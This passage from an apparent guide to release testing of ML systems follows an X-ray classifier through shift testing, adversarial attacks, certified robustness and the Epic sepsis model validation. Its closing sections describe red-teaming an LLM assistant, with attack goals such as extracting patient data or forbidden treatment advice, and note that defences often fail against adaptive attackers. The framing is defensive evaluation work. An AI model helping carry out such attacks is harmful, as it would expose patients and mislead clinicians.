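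This caution means that patients get improvements later. When the simulated developer offered a 4-point improvement in every round, sensitivity averaged 75.3% over the whole period under the strict policy, 77.1% when updates only had to match the last approved version, and 79.0% when every update went through. All three policies ended at about 80%. Feng, Emerson and Simon suggest that a fully automatic policy may not be best in the long run. Experts could review the product thoroughly every couple of years and leave the updates in between to the automatic rule.

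The guarantees also depend on testing with new data. Every test in the simulations used cases collected after the candidate was built, so a maker that applied the same policy to one fixed set of 500 images would also have the problem of reuse. The policy also fails if the ranking of the models keeps changing. In a simulation where an inferior model looked better during certain periods, the policy ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, while the original version would have had 77.3%. A follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), therefore looks for approval rules that still limit errors when the patients or their data change.

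## Testing under distribution shift

The hospitals that buy the X-ray software may have scanners and patients unlike those in the held-out test set, and their equipment and practices will change over the years. The maker can't test every difference, so it has to decide which ones matter and how large a drop in performance it will accept from each.

### From conditions to limits

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) splits that decision into which aspect of performance has to stay stable and which changes it has to withstand. Both depend on the use, the data and the type of model. Software for CT scans may have to cope with different scanner models, patient sizes and radiation doses, while a text classifier has to handle typos, substituted words and changes of style. Providers should tolerate a smaller loss of performance where errors can do more harm.

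The maker of the X-ray software can draw up its list of conditions from the instructions for use, an inventory of its customers' scanners, and past complaints. It then turns each condition into a test and sets a limit.

| Condition | What changes | Test | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner B | Inputs | 100 collapsed lungs X-rayed on scanner B | Sensitivity at most 5 points below the current release, at 95% confidence |
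| A hospital that supplied no training data | Inputs | A separate test set from that hospital | Sensitivity of at least 85%, at 95% confidence |
| Blurred images | Inputs | The regular test images at five levels of blur | Loss of at most 3 points at the strongest blur found in customers' images |
| Clinics where collapsed lungs are rare | Frequency of the outcome | Recalculation from sensitivity and specificity | At least one flag in five correct |
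| A hospital that wants only large collapses flagged | Right answer | The regular images with new labels | At most 6% false alarms |

AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, recommends a similar sequence in a non-binding guide to robustness under the AI Act. The provider sets goals and metrics, plans and runs experiments, analyses and interprets the results, and decides whether the system is robust enough. If it isn't, the provider returns to an earlier stage and may add metrics or redesign the experiments. Revising the tests this way is reasonable during development but risky at a release gate, because Article 9 requires thresholds to be set before testing. A provider that changes a threshold after a failed test should apply the new one to cases that did not inform the change.

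### What can change, and what a test can catch

*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) uses the term covariate shift for a change in the distribution of inputs, P(X), that leaves the right answer for any given input the same. A new scanner can cause such a shift. Makers can test for it before release if they can collect or artificially produce inputs like those the system will receive after the shift.

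The effect of a change in P(Y), how common each outcome is, can often be calculated with simple arithmetic. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, about 30% of the candidate's flags are correct where 2.2% of patients have a collapsed lung. In a clinic where 1% have one, only 16% are correct, which is below the minimum of one in five. The calculation assumes that the cases look the same in both places. If the clinic's patients mostly have small collapses, the software will find a smaller share of them, and the maker needs images from the clinic to measure that drop.

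A change in P(Y|X), the right answer for a given input, is the hardest to test. For example, a hospital might decide that only lung collapses large enough to need a drain count as urgent, so images of smaller collapses should no longer be flagged. If the maker knows the new definition, radiologists can relabel the test set and the pipeline can score the candidate again. Tests before release can't cover a definition that nobody has adopted yet, so the maker also needs to monitor the system after release.

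### Test suites and their successors

The most direct test uses data from a different place or a later date than the training data. WILDS, a collection of such tests from 2021, became a standard for researchers. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) describes two of its tasks. In one, models learn from satellite images taken between 2002 and 2013 and are scored on their accuracy on images from 2016 to 2018, in the region of the world where they do worst. In the other, models identify animals in photographs from camera locations not used in training. Tests like these use real changes, but they seldom show why a model fails. When a model does badly at a new hospital, the scanner, the patients and the way doctors label images may all have changed.

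*When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of how to detect harmful shifts, still uses several WILDS data sets and states what kind of change each contains. The Amazon reviews test a change of reviewers, who differ in vocabulary and in how they award stars. In the Waterbirds pictures, the background matches the type of bird in training but not in the test, so it becomes a misleading cue. A maker that classifies its own tests this way can see which kind of change its model fails to handle.

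Synthetic corruptions offer more control. ImageNet-C (2019) adds blur, noise, weather effects and digital artefacts to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. The images already have labels, and the tester can vary one corruption at a time to find the severity at which performance starts to fall.

Li and colleagues argue that ImageNet-C no longer tests a shift for models trained on web images, because those images already include much blur and noise. Their replacement, LAION-C, uses six rare distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with geometric shapes. The scores of nine web-trained models had a standard deviation of about 27 points on LAION-C, compared with an average of about 10 on older suites. The best of the 58 models in the main comparison matched or beat the best human participants.

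LAION-C is useful for ranking models but a poor source of pass marks. Li and colleagues set the hardest level so that either people or a common vision model could only guess, and the mosaic distortion does not occur in hospital X-rays. The X-ray maker should instead measure how blurred its customers' images are and test up to that level. It should also record which alterations the developers used in training. Training on blurred X-rays may well improve a model, but passing the blur test is then weak evidence of how it would handle a fault nobody had anticipated.

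Some conditions are too rare to collect data on, so the maker has to simulate them. AESIA suggests imitating droplets on a lens, vibration and overexposure. For X-rays, the maker could crop off the top of the lung, where air tends to gather when a patient stands. A failure on such images reveals a weakness, but the failure rate doesn't estimate how often hospitals will encounter it, because the maker chose how many of the images to produce.

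Testers can also vary the strength of a misleading cue. *SpurAudio* (2026) does this for models that learn to classify sounds from a few examples. In its hardest version, the background noise in a test recording matches that of examples from other classes as often as possible. Accuracy was lower on the shifted test than on the ordinary one, and lowest on the hardest version.

Recent test suites for text vary the topic, the writer or a misleading cue. A large language model's training data may include public suites of this kind (contamination), so private documents or texts written after the model's training cutoff are safer for a release gate.

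### Changing 5% of the words

AESIA's guide works through the example of a text classifier that helps police identify false crime reports. The main danger is that the system classifies a true report as false and nobody deals with it properly. A few chance words in a report should not be enough to cause this error.

To test for this, the provider selects equal numbers of true and false reports and makes copies of each, replacing a random 5% of the words with words from a broad Spanish vocabulary. It then compares the system's responses to the originals and the copies. AESIA calls this a test of "sensitivity", meaning how much the output changes when the input changes, not the share of real cases the system finds.

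The example has no pass limit, so a provider would have to add one before using the test as a release gate. The provider might require that fewer than 2% of true reports switch to "false". With 200 true reports and one altered copy of each, the provider could show this at 95% confidence only if none of them switched. Making ten copies of each report would help less than using ten times as many reports, because copies of the same report are not independent cases.

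A system that classified every report as true would get a perfect score on this test, so the provider has to measure accuracy as well. Random replacement can also change what a report means. In a report of 200 words it alters ten, and if one of them is "stolen", a different classification may be correct, so someone has to read a sample of the altered reports. The test also imitates ordinary variation poorly, since people who report crimes make typing errors and use regional expressions but don't insert words at random.

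### Scoring the worst slice

An average can hide a failure in one part of the data. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) reports results for systems that detect false news on a Chinese social network. One was 88.65% accurate overall, but 97.37% accurate on military topics and 75.00% on science. Two others had almost the same average accuracy, 91.58% and 91.63%, but their accuracy on their worst topics differed by 2.7 points.

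Judging models by their worst result instead of their average can change which one ranks first. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) compared standard training of text classifiers with a method meant to discourage reliance on unstable cues. With standard training, accuracy was 75.9% on clean text, 87.0% when a misleading cue agreed with the right answer, and 57.4% when it contradicted it. The other method scored 71.6%, 72.6% and 67.1%. Standard training has the higher average (73.4% against 70.4%), but its worst result is almost 10 points lower. A team could reasonably prefer standard training if it expects the cue to agree with the right answer in use, but is better off with the other method if it cannot predict this.

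However, the lowest score among many slices is partly due to chance. Suppose the 500 X-rays came from 20 hospitals, 25 from each, and the true sensitivity was 93% at every hospital. There would still be an 86% chance that at least one hospital scored 84% or lower. A maker that required every hospital to score at least 85% would block most such candidates for no good reason. A known difference in equipment is a better reason to single out a slice than a low score.

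### The candidate on scanner B

The maker of the X-ray software has chosen the two scanners as slices. The table divides the earlier comparison between them.

| Scanner | Current release finds | Candidate finds | Newly found | Newly missed | Change in points | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (400 X-rays) | 372 (93%) | 381 (95.25%) | 14 | 5 | +2.25 | +0.5 |
| B (100 X-rays) | 88 (88%) | 84 (84%) | 3 | 7 | −4.0 | −9.2 |
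| Both (500 X-rays) | 460 (92%) | 465 (93%) | 17 | 12 | +1.0 | −0.8 |

The candidate passes both overall rules, the 90% minimum and the 2-point margin. On scanner B, the standard error of the change is √(10/100 − 0.04²) / √100, or 3.14 points. The lower bound is therefore −4.0 − 1.645 × 3.14, or about −9.2 points. The limit for this slice is −5 points, so the gate blocks the release.

The limit requires evidence that the loss is small, and the lack of a statistically significant fall on scanner B does not provide it. The two releases disagree on only ten of the scanner's 100 images, and if they were equally good, the candidate would do worse on seven or more of those ten about 17% of the time. But the same 100 images are also compatible with the candidate missing nine more collapses per 100 patients who have one.

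The developer would have a stronger objection to the size of the slice. With 100 images and the same rate of disagreement, a candidate exactly as good as the current release would fail more often than it passed. The developer would need about 250 images of collapsed lungs from scanner B to give such a candidate an 80% chance of passing. With a 2-point margin, it would need about 1,500, which is why the slice has a wider margin than the whole set. If the developer collects more images, it should set the number in advance instead of adding a few at a time until the candidate passes.

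The overall gain would also disappear if scanner B took more than 36% of the X-rays of collapsed lungs at the hospitals using the software, compared with 20% in the test set. At 50%, the sensitivities in the table would average 90.5% for the current release and 89.6% for the candidate, below the declared 90%. The maker could retrain the model with more images from scanner B. It could also use the candidate only on scanner A and keep the current release on scanner B, as long as it tests and documents the combination as one product.

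### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model before independent researchers had tested it thoroughly. The model scores a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, every 15 minutes. Epic Systems, which sells medical-record software, reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

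*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, reports a test of a sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's health system between December 2018 and October 2019. The model's AUC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, it missed 1,709 of the 2,552 hospitalisations with sepsis (67%). It still raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalisations, and only about 12% of those alerts were correct.

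Part of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic developed the model with sepsis cases identified from billing codes and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health authorities and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but didn't use the clinically meaningful definition. Testing at more hospitals with the same billing-code definition would not have exposed this problem.

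Some tests outside Michigan also found poor performance. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* combined three studies with 922,754 cases and found an AUC of 0.65. The results varied greatly between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external tests with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. A maker that tested at only one new hospital could therefore have concluded that the model worked well or that it was no better than guessing, depending on the hospital.

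Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had each first tuned the model on their own past patients. The new version did better than the old one at all four. For the comparison, the researchers found the score at which the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases in each system.

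| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Correct alerts at that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

A gate that only checked for an AUC above 0.80 would pass the model everywhere. But at Emory's threshold of 37, the model would detect fewer than 60% of Michigan's sepsis cases. Differences in how common sepsis is don't fully explain the results. Sepsis is more than twice as common at Michigan as at MetroHealth, so if sensitivity and specificity were the same, a larger share of alerts would be correct at Michigan, but the share was smaller. Wong and colleagues suggest that Michigan's patients were more complex and that the model is better at predicting sepsis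 that begins before admission.

The figures may somewhat overstate the model's performance. The hospitals were already using the model, so its alerts could have prompted some of the tests and antibiotics the researchers used to identify sepsis. The researchers also left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood-count result, a group that made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases. Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital test the model on its own patients. For threshold-based software, this is the only way to know what a given score will mean at that hospital.

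### Does ordinary accuracy predict accuracy under shift?

A maker could skip most of this testing if results on the regular test set predicted results on other data. Miller and colleagues found strong evidence that they often do. They trained more than 3,000 models and compared each model's accuracy on held-out images from the original source with its accuracy on shifted images. After a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, the results for many kinds of shift fell almost on a straight line. The table shows how closely the results followed the line, where an R² of 1 is a perfect fit.

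| Shift | R² |
|---|---|
| Fog added to small photographs | 0.99 |
| Satellite images from later years, scored by worst region | 0.98 |
| Wildlife photographs from new cameras, pretrained models | 0.88 |
| The same photographs, models trained from scratch | 0.54 |
| Random noise added to small photographs | 0.44 |

The replication of ImageNet fits the pattern too, with an R² of 0.996. Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simplified model in which the images of each of two classes scatter around a centre. If a shift multiplies the distance between the centres by α and the scatter by γ, then, when the images have many dimensions,

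Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With α/γ = 0.7, models that score 92% and 93% on ordinary images would score about 83.7% and 84.9% on shifted ones. The better model stays ahead, but both lose about 8 points. The line can therefore help a team choose between two models. It cannot show that either of them reaches a fixed minimum unless somebody has already measured the slope for that particular shift.

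The exceptions include a case close to the X-ray software. On tissue slides from a hospital that was not in the training data, models with an ordinary accuracy of 95% scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Random noise also broke the linear pattern, although noise that varied in the same way as the images restored most of it (R² 0.93). In the simplified model, the pattern disappears when the shift distorts the data unevenly or when somebody chooses the shift to hurt the models under test.

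Models' accuracy on ordinary data can correlate strongly with their accuracy on shifted data overall, yet correlate negatively with their accuracy on much of that shifted data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays and tested them on a fifth. Accuracy on ordinary images had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on all 71,433 shifted test images. On a subset of 55,000, the correlation was −0.60, so models that did better on ordinary images tended to do worse on that subset.

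Salaudeen and colleagues used an optimisation method to search for images that would reverse the correlation, so the result does not mean that most patients at a new hospital would fare worse with a better model. It still deserves to be taken seriously, because they checked the subset on models that had played no part in selecting it, and random subsets kept the positive correlation. The subset also made some medical sense, as it included more patients with certain conditions of the lining around the lungs. Such subsets varied widely in size. One contained about half of a set of online comments, which they tested with language models from BERT to GPT-2, and another contained only 6% of a set of drawings and photographs.

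Misleading cues such as chest tubes are a likely cause. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that most popular shift tests leave such cues intact, so the straight-line correlation between accuracy on the original and shifted data partly reflects the choice of tests. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can make this correlation negative.

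A team with unlabelled images from a new hospital can get some evidence of whether the link holds there. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) compares how often pairs of models give the same answer on ordinary and on shifted data, which requires no labels for the shifted data. In tests on eight shifts, agreement followed a straight line when accuracy did, with almost the same slope, and the pattern was weak for agreement when it was weak for accuracy. But *ODP-Bench* (2025), which compares methods for predicting accuracy under shift, found that current ones fail when groups in the data differ in a strong misleading cue. Chest tubes could easily be such a cue, so the maker still needs labelled images from scanner B.

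## Testing against deliberate attack

A new scanner changes X-rays in the same way whether or not the software can handle the change, while an attacker looks for a change that makes the software fail. A test for attacks therefore has to measure the worst result an attacker could cause, and the maker first has to decide what kind of attacker to assume.

### The threat model

For the X-ray software, the maker might consider an attacker who wants it to miss a collapsed lung, has a full copy of the model, and can change each pixel by at most 4 of 255 brightness levels. Another attacker might know only which images the software flags and want to put a healthy patient's X-ray at the top of the reading list.

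A robustness score has no meaning without such a threat model. An attacker who could change every pixel by any amount could replace the X-ray with one of a healthy chest, and the candidate would find none of the collapsed lungs. If the attacker could change nothing, the candidate would find its usual 93%. The maker could get almost any figure in between by adjusting how much the attacker is allowed to change.

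The limit on alterations must also ensure that the right answer stays the same. If an alteration erased the edge of the collapsed lung, a radiologist would miss the collapse too, and the test would no longer reveal a fault in the software. Pal and colleagues checked for this by having clinicians read the altered images.

For classifiers, researchers usually express the limit as a distance. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines the threat model as the set of all inputs within a distance ε of the original. Two common distances are the largest change to any single pixel and the total change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On a grey image of 224 by 224 pixels, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1, changing every pixel by 4/255 gives a total change of about 3.5. A limit of 1 on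 the total change would rule out that attack but allow the attacker to turn one pixel from black to white.

Robust accuracy is the average, over all test cases, of the worst result within the allowed alterations:

robust accuracy = (1/n) × Σᵢ min { correct(z, yᵢ) : z in A(xᵢ) }

Here A(xᵢ) contains the original input xᵢ and every allowed alteration of it, and yᵢ is the right answer. The function correct(z, yᵢ) equals 1 if the system answers yᵢ for z and 0 otherwise. A case therefore counts as a failure if any one alteration leads to a wrong answer, even if the system handles all the others correctly. Applied only to the 500 X-rays that show a collapsed lung, the formula gives the software's robust sensitivity.

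### Searching for the worst alteration

Testers can't try every possible alteration to an X-ray, so they search for a harmful one. If they have the model, they can calculate its gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the output. The search changes all the pixels by a small step in the direction that makes the right answer less likely. If the resulting image exceeds the limit, the search replaces it with the nearest allowed image. It then repeats the process from the new image. Researchers call this method projected gradient descent (PGD).

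A search can miss a harmful alteration that exists. Croce and Hein identify two common causes in PGD. One is a fixed step size, which may suit one model and not another. The other is a model that gives its answers with extreme confidence. Its gradient can be so small that the computer rounds it to zero, which leaves the search without a direction. In one such model, the gradient was zero for almost every pixel. Dividing the model's internal scores by a constant restored the gradient without changing any of its decisions. The same attack then succeeded much more often, which showed that the first test had overstated the model's robustness.

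Croce and Hein therefore combined four attacks into a standard set called AutoAttack. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. The third also uses gradients but searches differently, and the fourth needs only the model's outputs, so a vanishing gradient does not stop it. They ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10 points.

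Suppose the X-ray candidate normally finds 465 of 500 collapsed lungs. One attack hides 60 of those 465, and another hides 70, including 40 that the first also hides. Tested alone, the first attack would suggest a robust sensitivity of 81% and the second 79%. But an attacker can choose whichever attack works on a given image, so together they hide 90 collapses. That leaves 375 of 500, or 75%.

Attack success rates can mislead because they often leave out cases that the system already got wrong. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), for example, counts only cases that the system classified correctly before the attack. By that definition, the two attacks on the X-ray software have a success rate of 90 out of 465, or 19.4%. A hospital that subtracted this from 100% would expect a robust sensitivity of about 81%, but the actual figure is at most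 75%.

Robust sensitivity is "at most" 75% because a better attack could hide more collapses, while no later result can undo the 90 that these attacks hid. The one-sided 95% lower confidence bound for 375 out of 500 is about 71.6%, but it accounts only for the choice of X-rays, not for alterations that the search missed. A gate that requires a lower bound of 70% can therefore still pass software whose true robust sensitivity is 50%.

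AutoAttack suits a release gate because it runs the same way every time, so developers cannot weaken it by choosing convenient settings. According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), it became popular because it has fixed settings, checks automatically that its searches have converged, and combines different kinds of attack. But Croce and Hein present it as the minimum test for a new defence, not the strongest possible attack. A 2019 checklist for evaluating defences also calls for adaptive attacks, which the tester designs for the particular defence. For example, if the developers add a filter that rejects suspicious X-rays, the tester should attack the filter and the model together.

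### Current scores and the cost of robustness

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared ordinary models with 186 models that do the same tasks but were trained to resist attacks. The table shows the most robust model in each group, as measured by AutoAttack. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes instead of 10.

| Images | Largest allowed alteration | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary model, without attack |
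|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 of 255 levels per colour value | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Total change of 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 of 255 levels per colour value | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4 of 255 levels per colour value | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

The two CIFAR-10 results differ by 12 points, which shows how much a score depends on the threat model. All the robust accuracies are upper limits. The newest model in the survey is from 2024.

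Part of the gap in ordinary accuracy exists because the best ordinary models also use better designs. When Bunzel compared only models with exactly the same design, training for robustness still lowered ordinary accuracy by 4 to 14 points on average, depending on the task. A loss of 4 points would reduce the X-ray candidate's sensitivity from 93% to 89%, below the declared 90%. The maker would then have to decide whether the attack is likely enough to justify missing more collapsed lungs in everyday use.

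Results on medical images show how much the training method matters. *SORA* (2026) presents a fast form of adversarial training, and its model for the PathMNIST tissue images scored 84.88% on ordinary images and 35.54% under AutoAttack. Another fast method produced a model that scored 74.86% on ordinary images but only 1.90% under attack. That model had lost ordinary accuracy and gained almost no protection, so a maker cannot assume that adversarial training has worked without testing the model. Mouton and colleagues' adversarially trained model scored higher under attack on the same collection, at 57.45%, but the attacker could change each pixel by only 4 levels instead of 8.

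### Proving that no allowed alteration succeeds

Certified methods prove that no alteration of a particular input within a stated distance can change the system's answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test cases that the system classifies correctly and that have such a proof. It gives a lower limit on robust accuracy.

The most widely applicable method is randomised smoothing, which turns any classifier into a new one with certified robustness to adversarial attack (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*).

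1. The system makes many copies of the input and adds different random noise to each. The noise has a standard deviation of σ.
2. The original classifier gives an answer for every copy, and the most common answer becomes the new classifier's answer.
3. The system calculates p, a lower confidence bound on the probability that the original classifier gives this answer for a noisy copy. If p is above one half, the new classifier's answer cannot change within a total distance of

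R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and the radius R is about 1.16. The proof works because a small alteration can shift the noisy copies only slightly. If nearly all the copies get the same answer, a small shift cannot change the majority answer, whatever the classifier's internal design.

The noisy copies are a sample, so establishing a high value of p takes many of them. At the 99.9% confidence that Cohen and colleagues used, a bound of 0.99 requires 688 copies that all get the same answer. Even 100,000 unanimous copies would raise the radius only to about 1.9, well short of the 3.5 needed to cover a change of 4 levels to every pixel of the X-ray. The maker could therefore have a valid certificate that does not cover the attacker in its own threat model.

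More noise extends the radius but makes the images harder to classify. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5 with a classifier that was 67% accurate without an attack. At a radius of 3, they certified only 12%, with a best classifier that was 44% accurate without an attack. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) notes that useful certificates usually also require training the original classifier on noisy images, so a maker can rarely add smoothing to a finished product without retraining it.

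Certification is also slow, typically requiring 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the model per input. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet image on the graphics card they used. At that speed, 500 X-rays would take about 15 hours, which is feasible for a monthly release but not for every change a developer submits.

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the hospital has to use that version too. The classifier needs fewer copies to classify an image than to certify the result, but it abstains if the vote is too close. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' classifier took 0.15 seconds per image and abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can also provoke abstentions. The X-ray software should therefore refer any image it abstains on to a radiologist, and the gate should count these images towards the radiologists' workload.

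Other certified methods avoid sampling. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) designed a network whose output cannot change by more than the input does. If the right answer leads by a wide enough margin, no small alteration can overturn it, and the proof is certain rather than very probable. Their largest model, with about 2 billion parameters, was 41.0% accurate on ImageNet, with a certified accuracy of 22.4% at a radius of 1. Cohen and colleagues certified 37% at that radius with sampling in 2019, so methods that avoid sampling still have considerably lower certified accuracy.

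A certified result and an attack test can together give a range for the true figure, provided they use the same classifier and threat model. Suppose a certified method proves that the software finds 300 of the 500 collapsed lungs under any allowed alteration, and the software still finds 375 when attacked. Its robust sensitivity on these images is between 60% and 75%, so it passes a gate that requires 55% and fails one that requires 80%. If the gate requires 70%, the result is inconclusive, and a maker that carries the burden of proof should treat it as a fail.

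In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, measured robustness was higher than certified accuracy in every comparison, by up to 30 points. The paper attributes the size of this gap to a cautious bound based on only 200 noisy copies. The attacks may also explain some of it, because the testers developed them on a different model, and such attacks are often weaker than those developed directly against the tested system.

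### Formal and statistical methods in ISO/IEC 24029

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish ISO/IEC 24029, a series of documents on assessing the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2021) is a technical report that gives an overview. Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) is an international standard on formal methods, which use mathematical reasoning to establish whether a network has a stated property. Part 3 will cover statistical methods. ISO/IEC (2025) circulated a draft of it for comment, dated 8 December 2025, and voting on it has since closed.

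Under Part 2, a formal method can produce a mathematical proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result, according to a summary of ISO/IEC (2023). The maker could use such a method to check whether any change of up to 4 levels per pixel would make the software miss the collapse in a particular X-ray. With a proof, the maker could count the image as robust. A counterexample would be an altered X-ray that the software gets wrong, which the developers could examine. An inconclusive result usually means the problem was too large for the method, and it should not count as a success at the gate.

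AESIA distinguishes local robustness, which concerns alterations of a particular input, from global robustness, which concerns every possible input. A local proof might show that a classifier still recognises a certain picture of a car after it is rotated by 5 degrees, but that proof does not apply to other pictures. Proofs for 500 X-rays are therefore results from a sample, and the maker needs a confidence bound to draw conclusions about future patients. A global proof would avoid that step, but the maker would first have to define every valid input. This is feasible for a system that uses age and blood pressure, but much harder for one that uses pixels, because individual pixels mean little.

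Formal methods also need more processing power and memory than other approaches. AESIA gives the example of a provider that cannot find a suitable formal method for its employee promotion system and combines statistical and empirical tests instead.

Statistical methods can estimate how often random alterations cause a failure. This rate helps assess the risk from blur or electronic noise, but it is a poor guide to attacks. If one alteration in a million makes a model miss a collapsed lung, a test with 10,000 random alterations has a 99% chance of not finding one, while an attacker who follows the model's gradient may find one in seconds.

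### Attack suites for language models

Text has no simple equivalent of the limit on brightness changes used in image tests. Two requests can mean the same thing without sharing a word, and adding "not" can reverse an instruction. Testers of language-model systems therefore usually group attacks by what the attacker is trying to achieve and which parts of the system they can reach. Each group needs its own definition of a successful attack, written before the test.

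Suppose the maker of the X-ray software adds a language-model assistant that answers staff questions about the reading list. The assistant's test suite has three classes of attack, with 200 attempts each. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal.

| Attacker's goal | Successes in 200 attempts | Attack success rate | Upper confidence bound (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
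| Obtain another patient's data | 0 | 0% | 1.5% |
| Change a patient's place in the reading list | 2 | 1% | 3.1% |
| Get treatment advice that the assistant must not give | 16 | 8% | 11.9% |

The overall success rate is 18 out of 600, or 3%. A rule that allowed 5% overall would pass the assistant despite its weakness on treatment advice. The maker should set a separate limit for each class, with the strictest limits where a successful attempt would do the most harm. If another language model decides which attempts succeeded, the pass rule also has to allow for that grader's errors.

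The result in the first row is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an assistant that reveals a patient's data in up to about 1.5% of attempts. If the true success rate were r, the chance of seeing no successes in 200 independent attempts would be (1 − r)²⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when r is about 1.5%. To lower the upper bound to 0.5%, the maker would need about 600 attempts without a success, and for 0.1% it would need about 3,000.

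Attempts that vary a single idea are not independent cases. If the 200 attempts consisted of 20 ideas in ten wordings each, and the assistant always responded the same way to all ten wordings of an idea, the upper bound would be about 14%.

The bound also holds only for attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test. If testers sampled the 200 attempts from a public collection, the 1.5% applies to that collection. It does not cover an attacker who studies the assistant and invents a new attack, because a random sample of old attacks does not represent new ones.

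A low success rate per attempt can also give a false sense of security when attackers can try again. If each attempt independently had a 1.5% chance of success, someone who made 50 attempts would have a 53% chance of succeeding at least once. The threat model should therefore state how many attempts an attacker gets before the system or its staff stop them. The gate can then test whole sequences of attempts and count how many end in a success.

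#### What human red teams add

A red team is a group of people who try to make a system fail, as an attacker would. Its members can learn from the system's responses and change their approach, which a fixed suite cannot do. They can also find attack classes that the suite left out, or combine weaknesses in the model with weaknesses in the surrounding software. For the X-ray assistant, the team should include someone who knows how hospitals work, because a request that seems harmless to a security specialist might give away a patient's identity to a colleague.

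Each successful attack by a red team proves that a weakness exists, but the team's results do not give a general attack success rate. Its members concentrate on whatever looks promising, so three successes in 100 attempts do not imply that 3% of attacks would succeed. If the team finds nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on the team's skill, time and access to the system. Finding nothing is much stronger evidence when the team is two experts with a month and full access than when it is ten volunteers with an afternoon. The maker should therefore record all three factors.

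The red team and the suite work best together. When the team finds a weakness, testers can write a range of related attacks for the suite. The gate can then check every later release for the same weakness, a check that would take far too long by hand.

### Fixed suites and fresh attacks

A fixed suite suits regression testing, which checks whether a new version has lost something the old one could do. Suppose the same 600 attempts succeed 24 times against the current version of the assistant and 18 times against the candidate. Differences in the attacks' difficulty cannot explain the improvement, because the attacks are identical. The maker can also look for attempts that succeed only against the candidate. Because a language model's answers vary, the maker should repeat these attempts before concluding that the candidate has a new weakness.

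Over time, the same suite becomes less useful as evidence of security. Developers fix the failures they see, and each fix may block a particular wording without removing the weakness behind it. If the suite is public, its attacks may also end up in the model's training data. Attackers also keep developing new methods. The suite's attack success rate can therefore fall to zero while the system remains easy to attack. Recent work has found that defences tested only against fixed lists of attacks often fail once attackers adapt to them.

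Nolte and colleagues similarly conclude that the AI Act's requirement of resilience against attacks means providers have to reassess regularly what level of protection is appropriate, because attackers keep changing their strategies and nobody can anticipate every attack. A test suite that was adequate for the first release may not be three years later, even if the product has not changed.

The maker can deal with this by keeping a fixed core of attacks for comparison and adding a new set at regular intervals. The following refresh rule might work for the assistant.

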